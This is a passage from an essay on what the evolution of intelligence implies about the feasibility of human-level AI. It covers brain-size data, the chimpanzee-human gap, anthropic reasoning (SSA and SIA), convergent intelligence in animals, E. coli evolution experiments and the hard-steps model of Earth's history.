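Body mass is the weak point in Püschel and colleagues' data. Of the 285 skulls, 184 had no body-mass estimate, so the team gave each one a random value from the range for its species. This would tend to hide any link between brain and body size within a species, which could explain why the team found none. However, the result was the same when they filled the gaps by another method, and the link is also weak in living people and other primates. Dividing the fossils into species in other ways did not change the main findings.

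Brains in the human line therefore probably grew gradually, though faster towards the end. Püschel and colleagues consider the acceleration consistent with a feedback in which larger brains supported more complex societies, technology or language, which in turn favoured still larger brains. Growth driven by such a feedback can look sudden on a timescale of billions of years, even if no single step was large.

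### The gap between chimpanzees and humans

Gradual growth in brain size does not rule out a sudden change in ability. Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but the difference in what the two species have built is far greater. Yudkowsky thinks a fairly small change to an ape's brain made it capable of a much wider range of tasks. A brain that evolved for making hand axes and outwitting other people turned out to be good enough for nuclear physics. On this view, intelligence has thresholds, and AI systems might cross one abruptly.

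The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has a different explanation, which Ngo quotes and evaluates in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Natural selection was not favouring the ability to design technology, do science or accumulate culture in chimpanzees, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could remain unused for a long time. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, who may gain little by teaching others, even if the whole group would benefit greatly. Once conditions changed and selection began to favour these abilities, they improved quickly.

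One reader of *Continuing the takeoffs debate* draws a comparison with a physicist who finally needs abstract algebra and learns it much faster than a beginner would. Someone who saw only the algebra scores would notice a sudden jump, although the physicist's general mathematical skill had been growing for years.

Ngo considers three reasons why other animals lack advanced culture, by which he means skills such as language, imitation and teaching, and gives a very rough probability that each is the most important.

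| Possible reason | Probability | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is not very useful without near-human abilities in other areas | 40% | Thresholds |
| Selection did not favour culture directly | 45% | Christiano's |
| Culture is too complex to evolve without near-human abilities in other areas | 15% | Thresholds |

For the first reason, Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately animals copy one another. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, the first failure comes on average at the 10th copy, compared with the 20th at 95 per cent and the 100th at 99 per cent. So a small improvement in memory or attention could make culture much more useful. Another reader objects that the number of skills a group can pass on might still grow gradually, because some skills are easier to copy than others. Catching a fish, for example, is easier to teach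 than building a house.

Ngo's main doubt about Christiano's explanation is whether the gap between individual and group benefit could have kept culture from evolving in chimpanzees. Altruism faces the same obstacle, yet it evolved in many animals, probably starting among relatives. If simple forms of culture would have been even more useful to chimpanzees, it is hard to see why they did not spread the same way. Ngo still finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

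In the discussion, Ngo proposes a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for progress towards a technological civilization until they build one. Christiano's explanation implies fairly steady progress, while Ngo leans slightly towards expecting a jump like the human one. Nobody can run the experiment, and the fossils do not settle the question. A late shift in selection towards general ability would be expected to accelerate brain growth, but so could a feedback loop that carried brains past a threshold. The two explanations can also both be true, with a late change in selection explaining when the jump happened and a threshold explaining its size.

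Christiano infers that AI should improve more steadily than human ancestors did, because developers have been trying to make it useful all along. Ngo replies that developers can also overlook simple improvements for years, as many researchers did when they dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. The reader who made the comparison with physics answers that developers don't have to be clever for progress to be steady, as long as they keep judging systems by their usefulness. This answer works well for abilities that developers measure, but an ability that none of their tests covers could still improve abruptly, as Christiano thinks general ability did in human ancestors.

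## Whether our existence shows that intelligence evolves easily

A threshold or a late change in selection might explain how apes became human, but neither shows how likely life on a planet is to get as far as apes. A gradual change can also be improbable, as it was for the breeder who needed ten rare mutations. Many writers have nevertheless taken the fact that human intelligence evolved as a sign that producing it can't be extremely hard, and have drawn conclusions about machines from that.

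### The evolutionary argument

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that evolution and technology face the same limits, because both try many possibilities, keep the best and combine successes. He concluded that if something evolved, designing an equally good one is "not an impossibly difficult task". He compared this with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and a few decades after the first aeroplanes people were flying far better than any animal. The early inventors had lacked power, and Moravec thought AI had the same problem, since computers were about a million times too slow to match the human nervous system. He expected engineers could close the gap in ten years, which was far too optimistic.

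The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce it in machines before long.

Chalmers concludes that human-level AI will exist before long, by which he means within centuries, unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. The case for the second premise is that people have foresight, which evolution lacked, so they should be faster.

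Chalmers also lists ways to resist the argument. Evolution might have had help from a superior intelligence, used processes that no machine can copy, needed a history too complex to repeat, or had "an enormous amount of luck". He therefore adds to both premises the condition that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Anyone who believes in divine help or extraordinary luck must then reject the first premise, which Chalmers still finds plausible. Biology gives good reasons to doubt that anyone intervened, but luck is much harder to rule out, because a very lucky planet and an ordinary one could look the same to the people living on it.

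### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two easily confused arguments. One treats evolution's success as a sign that some method can manage the problem of producing intelligence, while the other proposes to repeat evolution on a computer.

| Step | Argument from problem difficulty | Argument from evolutionary algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evolution produced human intelligence | The same |
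| 2 | If it did, then doing so was not hard for evolution | The same |
| 3 | If it was not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers | Computers will before long be fast enough to repeat the relevant evolution |
| 4 | If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before long | – |
| Conclusion | Engineers will build human-level AI before long | Evolutionary algorithms will produce human-level AI before long |

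Nobody in this debate disputes step 1, and Shulman and Bostrom are willing to grant step 4. They doubt that computers will be fast enough to repeat evolution, for the reasons given earlier. Their main concern is step 2, which both arguments need. If only one living planet in a thousand produced intelligence, a program would have to repeat the whole process about a thousand times to have a good chance of success.

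They describe two extreme scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, there are many simple algorithms for intelligence, and a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human-level brains, so human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life.

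One prominent biologist was even more pessimistic than the second scenario. According to *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), Francisco Ayala put the chance that an intelligent species evolves on an Earthlike planet with single-celled life at less than one in 10¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. George Gaylord Simpson, Theodosius Dobzhansky and Ernst Mayr also thought that intelligence must be extremely rare. They reasoned that mutations are not directed toward distant goals, and that very few of the enormous number of paths open to evolution lead to intelligence.

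An exact figure like Ayala's would have to count every path that leads to intelligence, including those evolution did not take. In Avida, the sequence of mutations behind any one successful program was extremely unlikely, yet 23 of 50 populations evolved the hardest function, EQU. Nobody knows how to count the paths to intelligence, so Ayala's number deserves little trust. The same ignorance makes it hard to prove that intelligence is common.

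### Bats and brains

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth does not settle whether it evolves easily. Whether it evolves easily or only rarely, all observers will find that it evolved on their own planet, since otherwise they would not be there. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

Most evolved traits don't have this problem. Suppose that echolocation, the sonar that bats use, exists on either 1 per cent or 100 per cent of the planets that have observers, and that both possibilities seem equally likely at first. Because people could have existed on a planet without echolocation, finding it here is evidence of how common it is. It makes the 100 per cent figure 100 times as likely as the 1 per cent figure, or about 99 per cent probable. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman calls this inference sensible but the same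 inference about intelligence suspect.

He says the difficulty is deciding which group of planets Earth is typical of. If Earth is like a random draw from all planets with life, finding intelligence here multiplies the odds of Non-hard Intelligence over Hard Intelligence by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. If it is like a random draw from planets with civilizations, the odds stay the same.

### Two rules for reasoning about your own existence

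Philosophers have proposed two main rules for such cases, and Shulman and Bostrom introduce them with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people; if tails, a thousand. Each person is alone in a numbered room. You know all this and then learn that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from your reference class, the group of observers you compare yourself with. Here that group is everyone God created. All of them are in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1 per cent are if it landed tails, so your room number makes heads 100 times as likely as tails.

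The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that, because you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. Tails produces 100 times as many people, so before you learn your room number, you should think tails 100 times as likely as heads. Learning your room number then cancels this out exactly.

| Rule | Chance of heads before you learn your room number | Chance of heads afterwards |
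|---|---|---|
| SSA | 50% | 99% |
| SIA | 1% | 50% |

The two rules agree about the room number. They disagree about whether your existence is itself evidence, which is also the difficulty with intelligence.

Suppose the reference class is all intelligent beings that evolved. In both scenarios, every one of them comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. Under SSA, observing that intelligence evolved on our planet therefore has the same probability in both scenarios, so the odds don't change. Under SIA, the odds of Non-hard Intelligence rise by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because that scenario has about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers.

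| Odds of Non-hard to Hard Intelligence at the start | After SSA | After SIA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 |
| 1 to 10²⁴ | 1 to 10²⁴ | 10⁹⁷⁶ to 1 |

The second row starts with evidence that makes Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as likely. Shulman and Bostrom remark that even then, a follower of SIA should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve. To justify that bet, the odds that intelligence is not hard to evolve need only exceed 10¹² to 1.

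### The size of the universe

The result for SSA holds only in a very large universe. Suppose there were just 10²² planets with life. Under Hard Intelligence, the chance that any of them produced observers would be 10⁻⁹⁷⁸, whereas under Non-hard Intelligence it is practically certain that at least one would. The existence of any observers would then be overwhelming evidence against Hard Intelligence, even without SIA. Bostrom and Ćirković reason this way in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* about a toy universe that has only a 10⁻³⁰ chance of containing observers.

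Hard Intelligence is therefore believable only if there are something like 10¹⁰⁰⁰ living planets. That is more plausible than it sounds, since Bostrom and Ćirković think most cosmologists probably believe the universe is infinite.

An infinite universe causes a different problem for SIA, because it would contain infinitely many observers in both scenarios and counting them would not favour either one. Shulman and Bostrom note that both rules then need some further way to weigh observers. The obvious choice is the density of observers in space. This brings back the factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, but it is an extra assumption. SIA's followers can hardly avoid the issue, because if they give any chance at all to an infinite universe with infinitely many people like themselves, SIA requires them to be certain of it.

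### The presumptuous philosopher

The main objection to SIA is that it lets people settle scientific questions without doing any science. In one of Bostrom and Ćirković's cases, physicists have two theories that fit the evidence equally well. Both describe a universe of the same vast size, but one universe has a trillion times as many observers. An easy experiment would show which theory is right. A philosopher who accepts SIA says the experiment is unnecessary because the theory with more observers is almost certainly true, and bets ten thousand dollars against one thousand on it.

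The philosopher loses the bet. The experiment gives a misleading result only one time in a million, but a trillion divided by a million is still a million, so the philosopher remains almost certain and accepts a second bet on a repeat of the experiment. Bostrom and Ćirković consider this foolish and reject SIA. If the factor were 10¹⁰⁰⁰ instead of a trillion, it would take 167 equally reliable, independent experiments, all favouring Hard Intelligence, to change the philosopher's mind.

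*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* defends the philosopher by arguing that you are more likely to exist if more people exist, so your existence is ordinary evidence that there are more people. The paper adds that nobody should be certain of SIA, and that anyone with doubts about it should still take experiments seriously.

This last point is sensible, but it removes most of SIA's force. Suppose someone is equally confident in SSA and SIA and averages their answers. The probability of Non-hard Intelligence then rises to 75 per cent from even odds, and to about 50 per cent from odds of a trillion trillion to one against. In the second case, the answer is the person's confidence in SIA, and facts about evolution barely affect it.

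SIA also has odd consequences for AI. It counts only observers whose evidence matches ours, and we see no sign of aliens. If intelligence were common and civilizations usually spread through space, one of them would probably have settled Earth before humans evolved. SIA therefore favours the view that intelligence evolves easily but something later stops it from spreading, such as the impossibility of travel between stars. Katja Grace pointed out that advanced AI might be good at overcoming such barriers, in which case the absence of visible aliens should lower our confidence that AI that powerful is possible. Shulman and Bostrom reply that SIA also makes it far more likely that we live in a computer simulation, which may make Grace's point irrelevant.

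### Doomsday and the wounded deer

SSA also has embarrassing consequences. The best known is the doomsday argument, which Bostrom (2001) illustrates with numbers in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*. About 60 billion people have lived so far. Suppose you think there is a 5 per cent chance that the total number of people who ever live will be 200 billion and a 95 per cent chance that it will be 200 trillion. If you are a random sample from everyone who will ever live, being roughly the 60 billionth person is a thousand times as likely under the smaller total. The odds of 5 to 95 become 5,000 to 95, so the chance that humanity will end fairly soon rises from 5 to 98 per cent without any new evidence about wars or diseases.

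In one of Bostrom's stranger cases, Adam and Eve are the only people alive, and they know that if they have a child, billions of people will follow. To spare Adam from hunting, they firmly decide to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave, which would ordinarily have a one in 10,000 chance of happening. If the deer comes, they are the only two people who will ever live. If it doesn't, and two billion people live in total, their chance of being among the first two was one in a billion. Under SSA, Adam should therefore consider the deer about 100,000 times as likely to come as not. Bostrom argues that Adam would not have magical powers, but accepts that he would have reason to expect the deer. Under SIA, he would have no such reason, because the larger number of people makes his existence more likely by the same factor that it makes his early position less likely.

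Defenders of SSA can avoid such results by narrowing the reference class to exclude future people. Bostrom and Ćirković favour a version in which the class depends on what the observer knows at the time. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* objects that people alive now are not special.

The choice of reference class matters just as much for evolution. SSA left the odds unchanged because the class contained only intelligent beings. Suppose it also contained simpler animals, and that these animals have experiences and are equally common in both scenarios. If one animal in a billion were as intelligent as a human under Non-hard Intelligence, only about one in 10¹⁰⁰⁹ would be under Hard Intelligence. Finding yourself to be human would then favour Non-hard Intelligence by the same factor as SIA does. So the odds can change by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ depending on whether a mouse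 counts as an observer, and Bostrom's paper leaves open what counts.

Given the state of these rules, our existence alone is a poor guide to how easily intelligence evolves. When Shulman and Bostrom add evidence from other intelligent animals and from the timing of evolution, they find strong support for step 2 under SIA and perhaps moderate support under SSA.

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a response to his critics, Chalmers accepted much of this. He was "fairly sympathetic" to SIA but gave the evolutionary argument only a secondary role. He preferred to rely on brain emulation, which means simulating a human brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. That argument does not depend on how likely brains were to evolve, because there are now billions of them to study.

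### From evolution to engineering

Even if intelligence evolved easily, engineers might not be able to build it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that step 3 of the argument from problem difficulty depends on confidence in human ingenuity, which needs separate evidence. If people were confident enough, they would not need the evolutionary argument, since they could expect engineers to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution.

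Shulman gives a reason for moderate confidence. Evolution has huge populations and a great deal of time, but it can only explore small changes that are immediately useful, whereas engineers can use theory and plan ahead, despite having less time and fewer resources. Fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission were hard for evolution and fairly easy for modern societies. What evolution achieved therefore sets an upper limit on how hard a problem is, and engineers should usually find the problem much easier than that limit.

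The advantage may vary from one problem to another. For a long time, intelligence looked like an exception. In the 1970s Moravec observed that computers did worst at the things people do most naturally, such as seeing, hearing and using common sense.

A forum post, *Computation complexity of AGI design*, uses the link between evolution and engineering to argue in the opposite direction. It compares designing a general intelligence to a family of mathematical problems for which no fast method is known, and concludes that designing one from scratch may be practically impossible. On this view, step 2 is false because evolution had limited resources too. Evolution succeeded only because even the least likely things happen somewhere in an infinite universe. The post divides human intelligence into an easy part, which natural selection could improve, and a hard part, which appeared by luck and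 which engineers would have to copy from human brains. One reader objected that a problem can be impractical to solve at large sizes but manageable at the size that matters. The author agreed that human-level intelligence might be such a case.

The AI of 2026 is strong evidence against the post's prediction. General-purpose models now write software, prove theorems and work on problems in almost every field, and their developers built them without copying the wiring of brains. People can still dispute whether these models meet Shulman and Bostrom's standard of matching humans in virtually every area. But it has become very hard to argue that the problem engineers face is extremely difficult in the sense that step 3 requires.

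*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still describes the evolutionary argument as a common one for the feasibility of human-level AI, but the argument now adds much less. According to step 3, if the problem was not hard for evolution, it will not be extremely difficult for engineers. If engineers have largely solved it, that statement is true however hard the problem was for evolution. Their success therefore supports the conclusion directly and is little or no evidence about step 2.

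AI's success does bear on step 2 a little. People would have existed whether or not AI worked, so, as with the bats, no selection effect guaranteed that they would see it succeed. Success is also more likely if many algorithms for intelligence are workable, as in Non-hard Intelligence, than if few are. Suppose engineers had a 90 per cent chance of succeeding in the first case and a 30 per cent chance in the second. Starting from even odds, their success would raise the probability of Non-hard Intelligence to 75 per cent. Those numbers are invented, but it seems more reasonable to think success is about three times as likely in the first case than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times.

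The factor should be modest because engineers did not have to repeat what evolution did. Supersonic aircraft, for example, are not evidence that supersonic birds were likely to evolve. Engineers used gradient descent instead of blind mutation, and they started with computers, so they skipped the origin of complex cells and of neurons, either of which might have been the improbable step.

Today's models also learned from an enormous amount of human writing. A defender of the forum post could say that this still copied the hard part, but from what brains produce rather than from their wiring. A system that became generally intelligent without learning from anything people had made would answer that objection and be much better evidence that algorithms for intelligence are easy to find, though it would still not show that blind mutation could find them.

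## Evidence from repeated evolution and from timing

The selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom describe guarantees only that observers will find intelligence, and whatever it required, among their own ancestors. Convergent evolution, in which similar traits evolve independently in separate lineages, therefore provides evidence of how easily a trait evolves, as in the example of echolocation in bats.

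Suppose that ten groups of animals outside the human line each had the same chance of evolving tool use, and that exactly three did. If the chance was one half, this would happen about 12 per cent of the time. If it was 1 in 1,000, this would happen about once in 8 million times. Three successes therefore favour the higher chance by a factor of about a million.

Biologists already reason this way about other traits. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that image-forming eyes evolved about 40 times. Ernst Mayr, who thought human-like intelligence must be extremely rare, concluded that evolving eyes was "not at all improbable".

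### Octopuses, crows and elephants

| Animals | Last common ancestor with humans | Some of their abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Solve puzzles, unscrew jars, carry shells as shields |
| Crows and ravens | 300 to 320 million years ago | Make tools, count, plan ahead |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Use tools, judge numbers, recognize themselves in mirrors |

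The common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Most of its descendants, such as earthworms, did not become clever. Octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that these animals are strong evidence against the idea that the improbable part of human evolution was getting from the first nervous systems to memory, learning and tool use. But each animal counts as a separate success only if its intelligence evolved separately. This is clear for octopuses, but biologists argued about birds for half a century.

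### How birds and mammals build their brains

Mammals do much of their reasoning with the neocortex, an outer sheet of brain tissue with six layers of neurons. Birds' neurons form clumps instead, which led early anatomists to assume that birds acted mostly by reflex. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) recounts how Harvey Karten found in the 1960s that one of these clumped regions, the dorsal ventricular ridge, contains circuits like those of the neocortex. He concluded that both groups had inherited the circuits from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos, found that the two structures grow from different places, and concluded that they had evolved separately.

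Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 used newer methods to compare the cells. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (2025), Rueda-Alaña and colleagues tracked neurons in chick, mouse and gecko embryos. The finished circuits were much alike, but they developed at different times, in a different order and in different brain regions. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats, which do the same job but grow differently.

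Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, catalogued the cells of the chicken brain and compared them with those of mice and lizards. They found similar circuits made of different kinds of neuron. The third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, looked at the stretches of DNA that control which genes are active in each type of cell. In neurons that inhibit others, these sequences are very similar in birds and mammals.

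Birds and mammals therefore seem to have evolved the circuits behind their intelligence separately, using some parts that both had inherited. The experts Quanta Magazine interviewed still disagreed about whether Karten or Puelles was closer to the truth. The bird case is weaker evidence about how easily intelligence evolves than a fully independent case would be.

### What the animals leave open

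The evidence from octopuses has the same problem of inherited parts. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, so all these animals began with neurons, and the origin of neurons could have been extremely lucky. Some less visible feature of their wormlike ancestor may also have been essential. Similarly, all eyes use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the animals' common ancestor already had, even though eyes look like dozens of separate inventions.

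Animal minds also might not be able to develop much further. Chess programs beat every human player, but their methods can't easily be extended to other kinds of thinking. The methods in a crow's brain might have a similar limit. If so, the evolution of crows would be weak evidence of how easily humans could evolve.

No other living species has reached human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that this is weaker evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve than it seems, because the first species to reach it may prevent others from following. Humans are the dominant tool users and have driven many species extinct.

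### Replaying evolution in bacteria

A trait that has evolved only once may have required a very rare event or ancestors that were already unusual. Richard Lenski, one of the Avida researchers, found a way to test between these explanations with living bacteria. In 1988 he started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same strain, and his laboratory froze samples every 500 generations so that researchers could later revive them and run evolution again.

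The bacteria lived on a little glucose in a solution that also contained plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't take in when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one of the twelve populations could take it in.

Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski published the reruns in 2008. If the ability to use citrate needed only a single very rare mutation, old and recent samples should have been equally likely to produce it, but if it depended on earlier changes, recent samples should have done better. Trillions of cells from the original strain and from the first 15,000 generations produced no citrate users, while some later samples did. At least one earlier mutation, present by about generation 20,000, had evidently made the ability easier to evolve.

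The environment also affected how readily the trait evolved. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues reported that *E. coli* evolved the same ability dozens of times, within about 100 generations, under conditions that rewarded it more strongly. So a trait that appeared in only one of twelve long runs was likely to evolve under other conditions. The same might be true of human intelligence, but there are no frozen samples of human ancestors from which to rerun evolution and check.

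### The hard-steps model

The timing of human evolution offers another kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter asked how long intelligence would take to evolve, on average, on a planet that stayed habitable forever. There was no obvious reason for the answer to be close to the Sun's lifetime. If it were much shorter, people should have appeared when Earth was young. If it were much longer, intelligence would never evolve on most planets, and would usually evolve late on the few where it did. People appeared about halfway through the Sun's lifetime, so Carter concluded that the average time was much longer than that lifetime and that intelligence was very rare.

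In his model, intelligence requires one or more hard steps, which are changes whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable. In *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson worked out what the history of a planet that completes these steps in time should look like, and explained the result with an analogy to lock-picking.

Someone has one hour to open five locks in order by trying combinations at random. The locks have one to five dials, and each extra dial makes a lock ten times as hard to open. You hear only about the rare attempts in which all five locks open in time.

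| Lock | Average time with no limit | Average time in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 hours | 0.0096 hours |
| 2 dials | 0.1 hours | 0.075 hours |
| 3 dials | 1 hour | 0.20 hours |
| 4 dials | 10 hours | 0.24 hours |
| 5 dials | 100 hours | 0.24 hours |
| Time left at the end | – | 0.24 hours |

The easy locks take about their usual time. The two hardest locks take the same time, although one is ten times as hard as the other, and about that much time is left at the end. A lock that normally took a million years would also average about a quarter of an hour here.

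A hard lock has a tiny chance of opening in any given minute, and that chance is the same in every minute. If you know only that it opened within the hour, every minute is about equally likely. With n hard locks, the opening times are therefore like n points thrown at random onto a line one hour long and then put in order. The points divide the line into n + 1 gaps, which all have the same average length. For a planet that is habitable for a time T, the expected time of step m out of n is

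m/(n + 1) × T

### Counting the steps for Earth

If people are the result of the last step, then m = n, and they should appear on average after n/(n + 1) of the habitable period. They appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed. Carter took the habitable period to be 10 billion years, the expected lifetime of the Sun in its present phase. Later studies found that Earth will become too hot, or its plants will run out of carbon dioxide, much sooner. Their estimates typically put the whole habitable period at 5.5 billion years.

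| Hard steps | Expected arrival of people, T = 10 billion years | Expected arrival, T = 5.5 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 billion years | 2.8 billion years |
| 2 | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 4.7 |

The best fit is one hard step with the longer period and four or five with the shorter one. These are averages with a wide spread. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) gives a range of three to six steps for the simple model.

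The model is better at ruling out large numbers of hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's calculation that, with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion habitable years left, only 21 per cent of planets that produce intelligent life would have produced it as early as Earth did. The same calculation gives about 1 per cent for twenty steps and less than one in a billion for a hundred. So if the model is right, human evolution did not depend on hundreds of extremely unlikely steps. It could still have depended on three or four, and the timing can't show how unlikely each of them was.

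### Mills and colleagues: waiting for the environment

Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells (the kind found in animals and plants), animals, and humans. Each apparently happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking it improbable.

But a trait can look unique because the other lines that evolved it died out. Biologists thought that complex cells had gained photosynthesis by absorbing a bacterium only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they recognized that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know of a second case.

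An innovation's early success can also prevent it from arising again. The first microbes to release oxygen may have outcompeted later ones that were just starting to evolve the ability. Life also filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life began.

Mills and colleagues explain the late arrival of humans by the slow rise of oxygen. The air had almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago. Complex cells needed at most 0.4 per cent of today's level and animals perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent, but people need more than half. Oxygen did not stay reliably above that threshold until about 400 million years ago, when 91 per cent of Earth's history so far had passed. Open fires need about 88 per cent of today's level, which the air probably reached at around the same time.

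Oxygen cannot explain everything in this account, because life and photosynthesis both began without it. Mills and colleagues therefore suggest other possible constraints, such as meteorite impacts and hot oceans. Animals may also have appeared hundreds of millions of years after there was enough oxygen for them, though the estimates are disputed. Still, the need for oxygen is a good reason why the evolution of humans would have been greatly delayed, and Carter had written that it was hard to think of any such reason.

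### Hanson's reply and the even spacing

In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson accepts that any one of the known transitions might have been delayed until the environment was right. But the transitions are spread roughly evenly through Earth's history, and the gaps between them are about as long as the time Earth has left. We would expect this pattern if there were hard steps, but Hanson thinks it must be a remarkable coincidence if there were none.

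Mills and colleagues calculate that the gaps between their five candidates average 0.84 billion years, close to the 0.92 billion that the model predicts for five steps in 5.5 billion years. But the model predicts equal gaps only on average, and five random points on a line usually leave some gaps much longer than others. Typically, the shortest would be about 0.15 billion years and the longest about 2.2 billion. The gaps between the candidates range from about 0.5 to 1.4 billion. Under the model, the chance that all six gaps, including those at the beginning and the end, would be at least half a billion years long is only about 2 per cent.

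Earth's history is therefore more regular than the hard-steps model predicts. Part of the reason may be that researchers prefer well-spaced candidates. The dates are also uncertain. *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* (Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues, 2025) reports estimates for the origin of modern complex cells that range from more than 2.5 billion years ago to less than 1 billion. Hanson is right that Mills and colleagues do not explain why the remaining time should match the gaps, but the even spacing is weaker evidence for hard steps than it first appears.

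Hanson also objects that the universe looks empty. He estimates that civilizations that spread visibly through space arise about once per million galaxies. If there were no hard steps in the past, something else must stop nearly all planets from getting that far. He suggests a "try-once step", in which a system gets one chance and is stuck with the result. Mills and colleagues reply in effect that people have searched too little of the sky for finding nothing to be puzzling.

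### Watson's delays

Watson keeps the hard steps but accepts that the planet took time to respond to them. Oxygen-producing photosynthesis began about half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air. Complex cells existed for a billion years or more before their descendants changed the planet enough for large animals. The next hard step could not happen during such a delay.

If the delays add up to D, the steps have only T − D in which to occur. Applying the original formula to that shorter period and then adding the delays back gives an expected time for the last step of

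(n × T + D)/(n + 1)

Watson takes T as about 5.7 billion years and D as 1.5 billion. The expected date for humans is then 4.3 billion years with two steps and 4.65 billion with three, on either side of the actual date. Without the delays, four steps would have fit best. Watson's preferred three steps are photosynthesis, complex cells and humans. He leaves out the general change from single cells to complex multicellular bodies because it happened several times.

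This seems the most reasonable version of the model, since the delays are well supported and Watson does not need every major change to be a fluke. But the more of Earth's history the delays account for, the less remains for hard steps to explain. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, by Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, also considers the rival explanation that frequent catastrophes delayed intelligence by repeatedly undoing evolution's progress.

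### What would settle the dispute

Astronomers may soon be able to test part of this by using telescopes to measure the gases around planets orbiting other stars. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich air should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. If Watson is right, astronomers may find planets with microbes and air like that of the early Earth, but almost certainly none with air like Earth's today.

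Oxygen alone would not be decisive, because it can build up without life. Watson suggests looking for oxygen together with a gas such as methane. The two react with each other, so something must keep replacing them. Evidence from Earth could also help, since a second, independent origin of complex cells in the fossil record would make it much harder to regard that step as a fluke.

Neither discovery would test the last step, from ape to human, because a galaxy could have many planets with forests and animals but only one with radio telescopes. Signs of technology on other planets would be direct evidence about that step, and Mills and colleagues expect such signs to be common if there are no hard steps of any kind.

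### From ape to human

Watson counts the last step as unlikely because only one species capable of technology is known, though he sees no fundamental reason why one could not have arisen at any time in the past 500 million years. Mills and colleagues doubt that the step was hard, since other species also use tools, solve problems and learn from one another. They suggest that human-like intelligence may even have evolved several times among hominins before one species displaced the rest. Hanson has suggested that if people died out but other large-brained animals survived, similar intelligence might evolve again fairly soon.

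A hard step could have occurred in the 6 million years since the split from chimpanzees, because the waiting time runs from the previous hard step, not from the split, and a quick step can follow a long wait. Under the model, two hard steps in so short a time are unlikely. If there were five in all and the last has just happened, the chance that any of the other four fell within the past 6 million years is about 0.5 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom therefore allow for at most one hard step since the split.

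Crows, elephants and octopuses suggest that much of what human intelligence requires was not hard to evolve once nervous systems existed. How hard the rest was can be judged partly from when animals first became as clever as crows. If that happened hundreds of millions of years ago, they had a very long time to go further, which supports Watson's view. If it happened recently, people may have appeared about as soon as could be expected. Oxygen levels do not show which is right, because there had been enough oxygen for about 400 million years. A long series of easy steps could also have taken that long, so the delay is only moderate evidence that the last step was hard.

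## Unplanned general abilities in trained machines

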